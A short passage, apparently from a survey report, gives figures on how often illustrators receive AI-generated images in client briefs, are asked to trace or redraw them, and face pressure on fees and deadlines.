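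Respondents are more reliable about what they saw for themselves. About 62 percent had received AI-generated images in a client's brief or reference material, and clients had asked 36 percent to trace, alter or redraw such an image. These clients still hired an illustrator, but they had already used AI to make the first draft. About 31 percent of respondents had faced pressure to accept lower fees, and 27 percent to deliver sooner.
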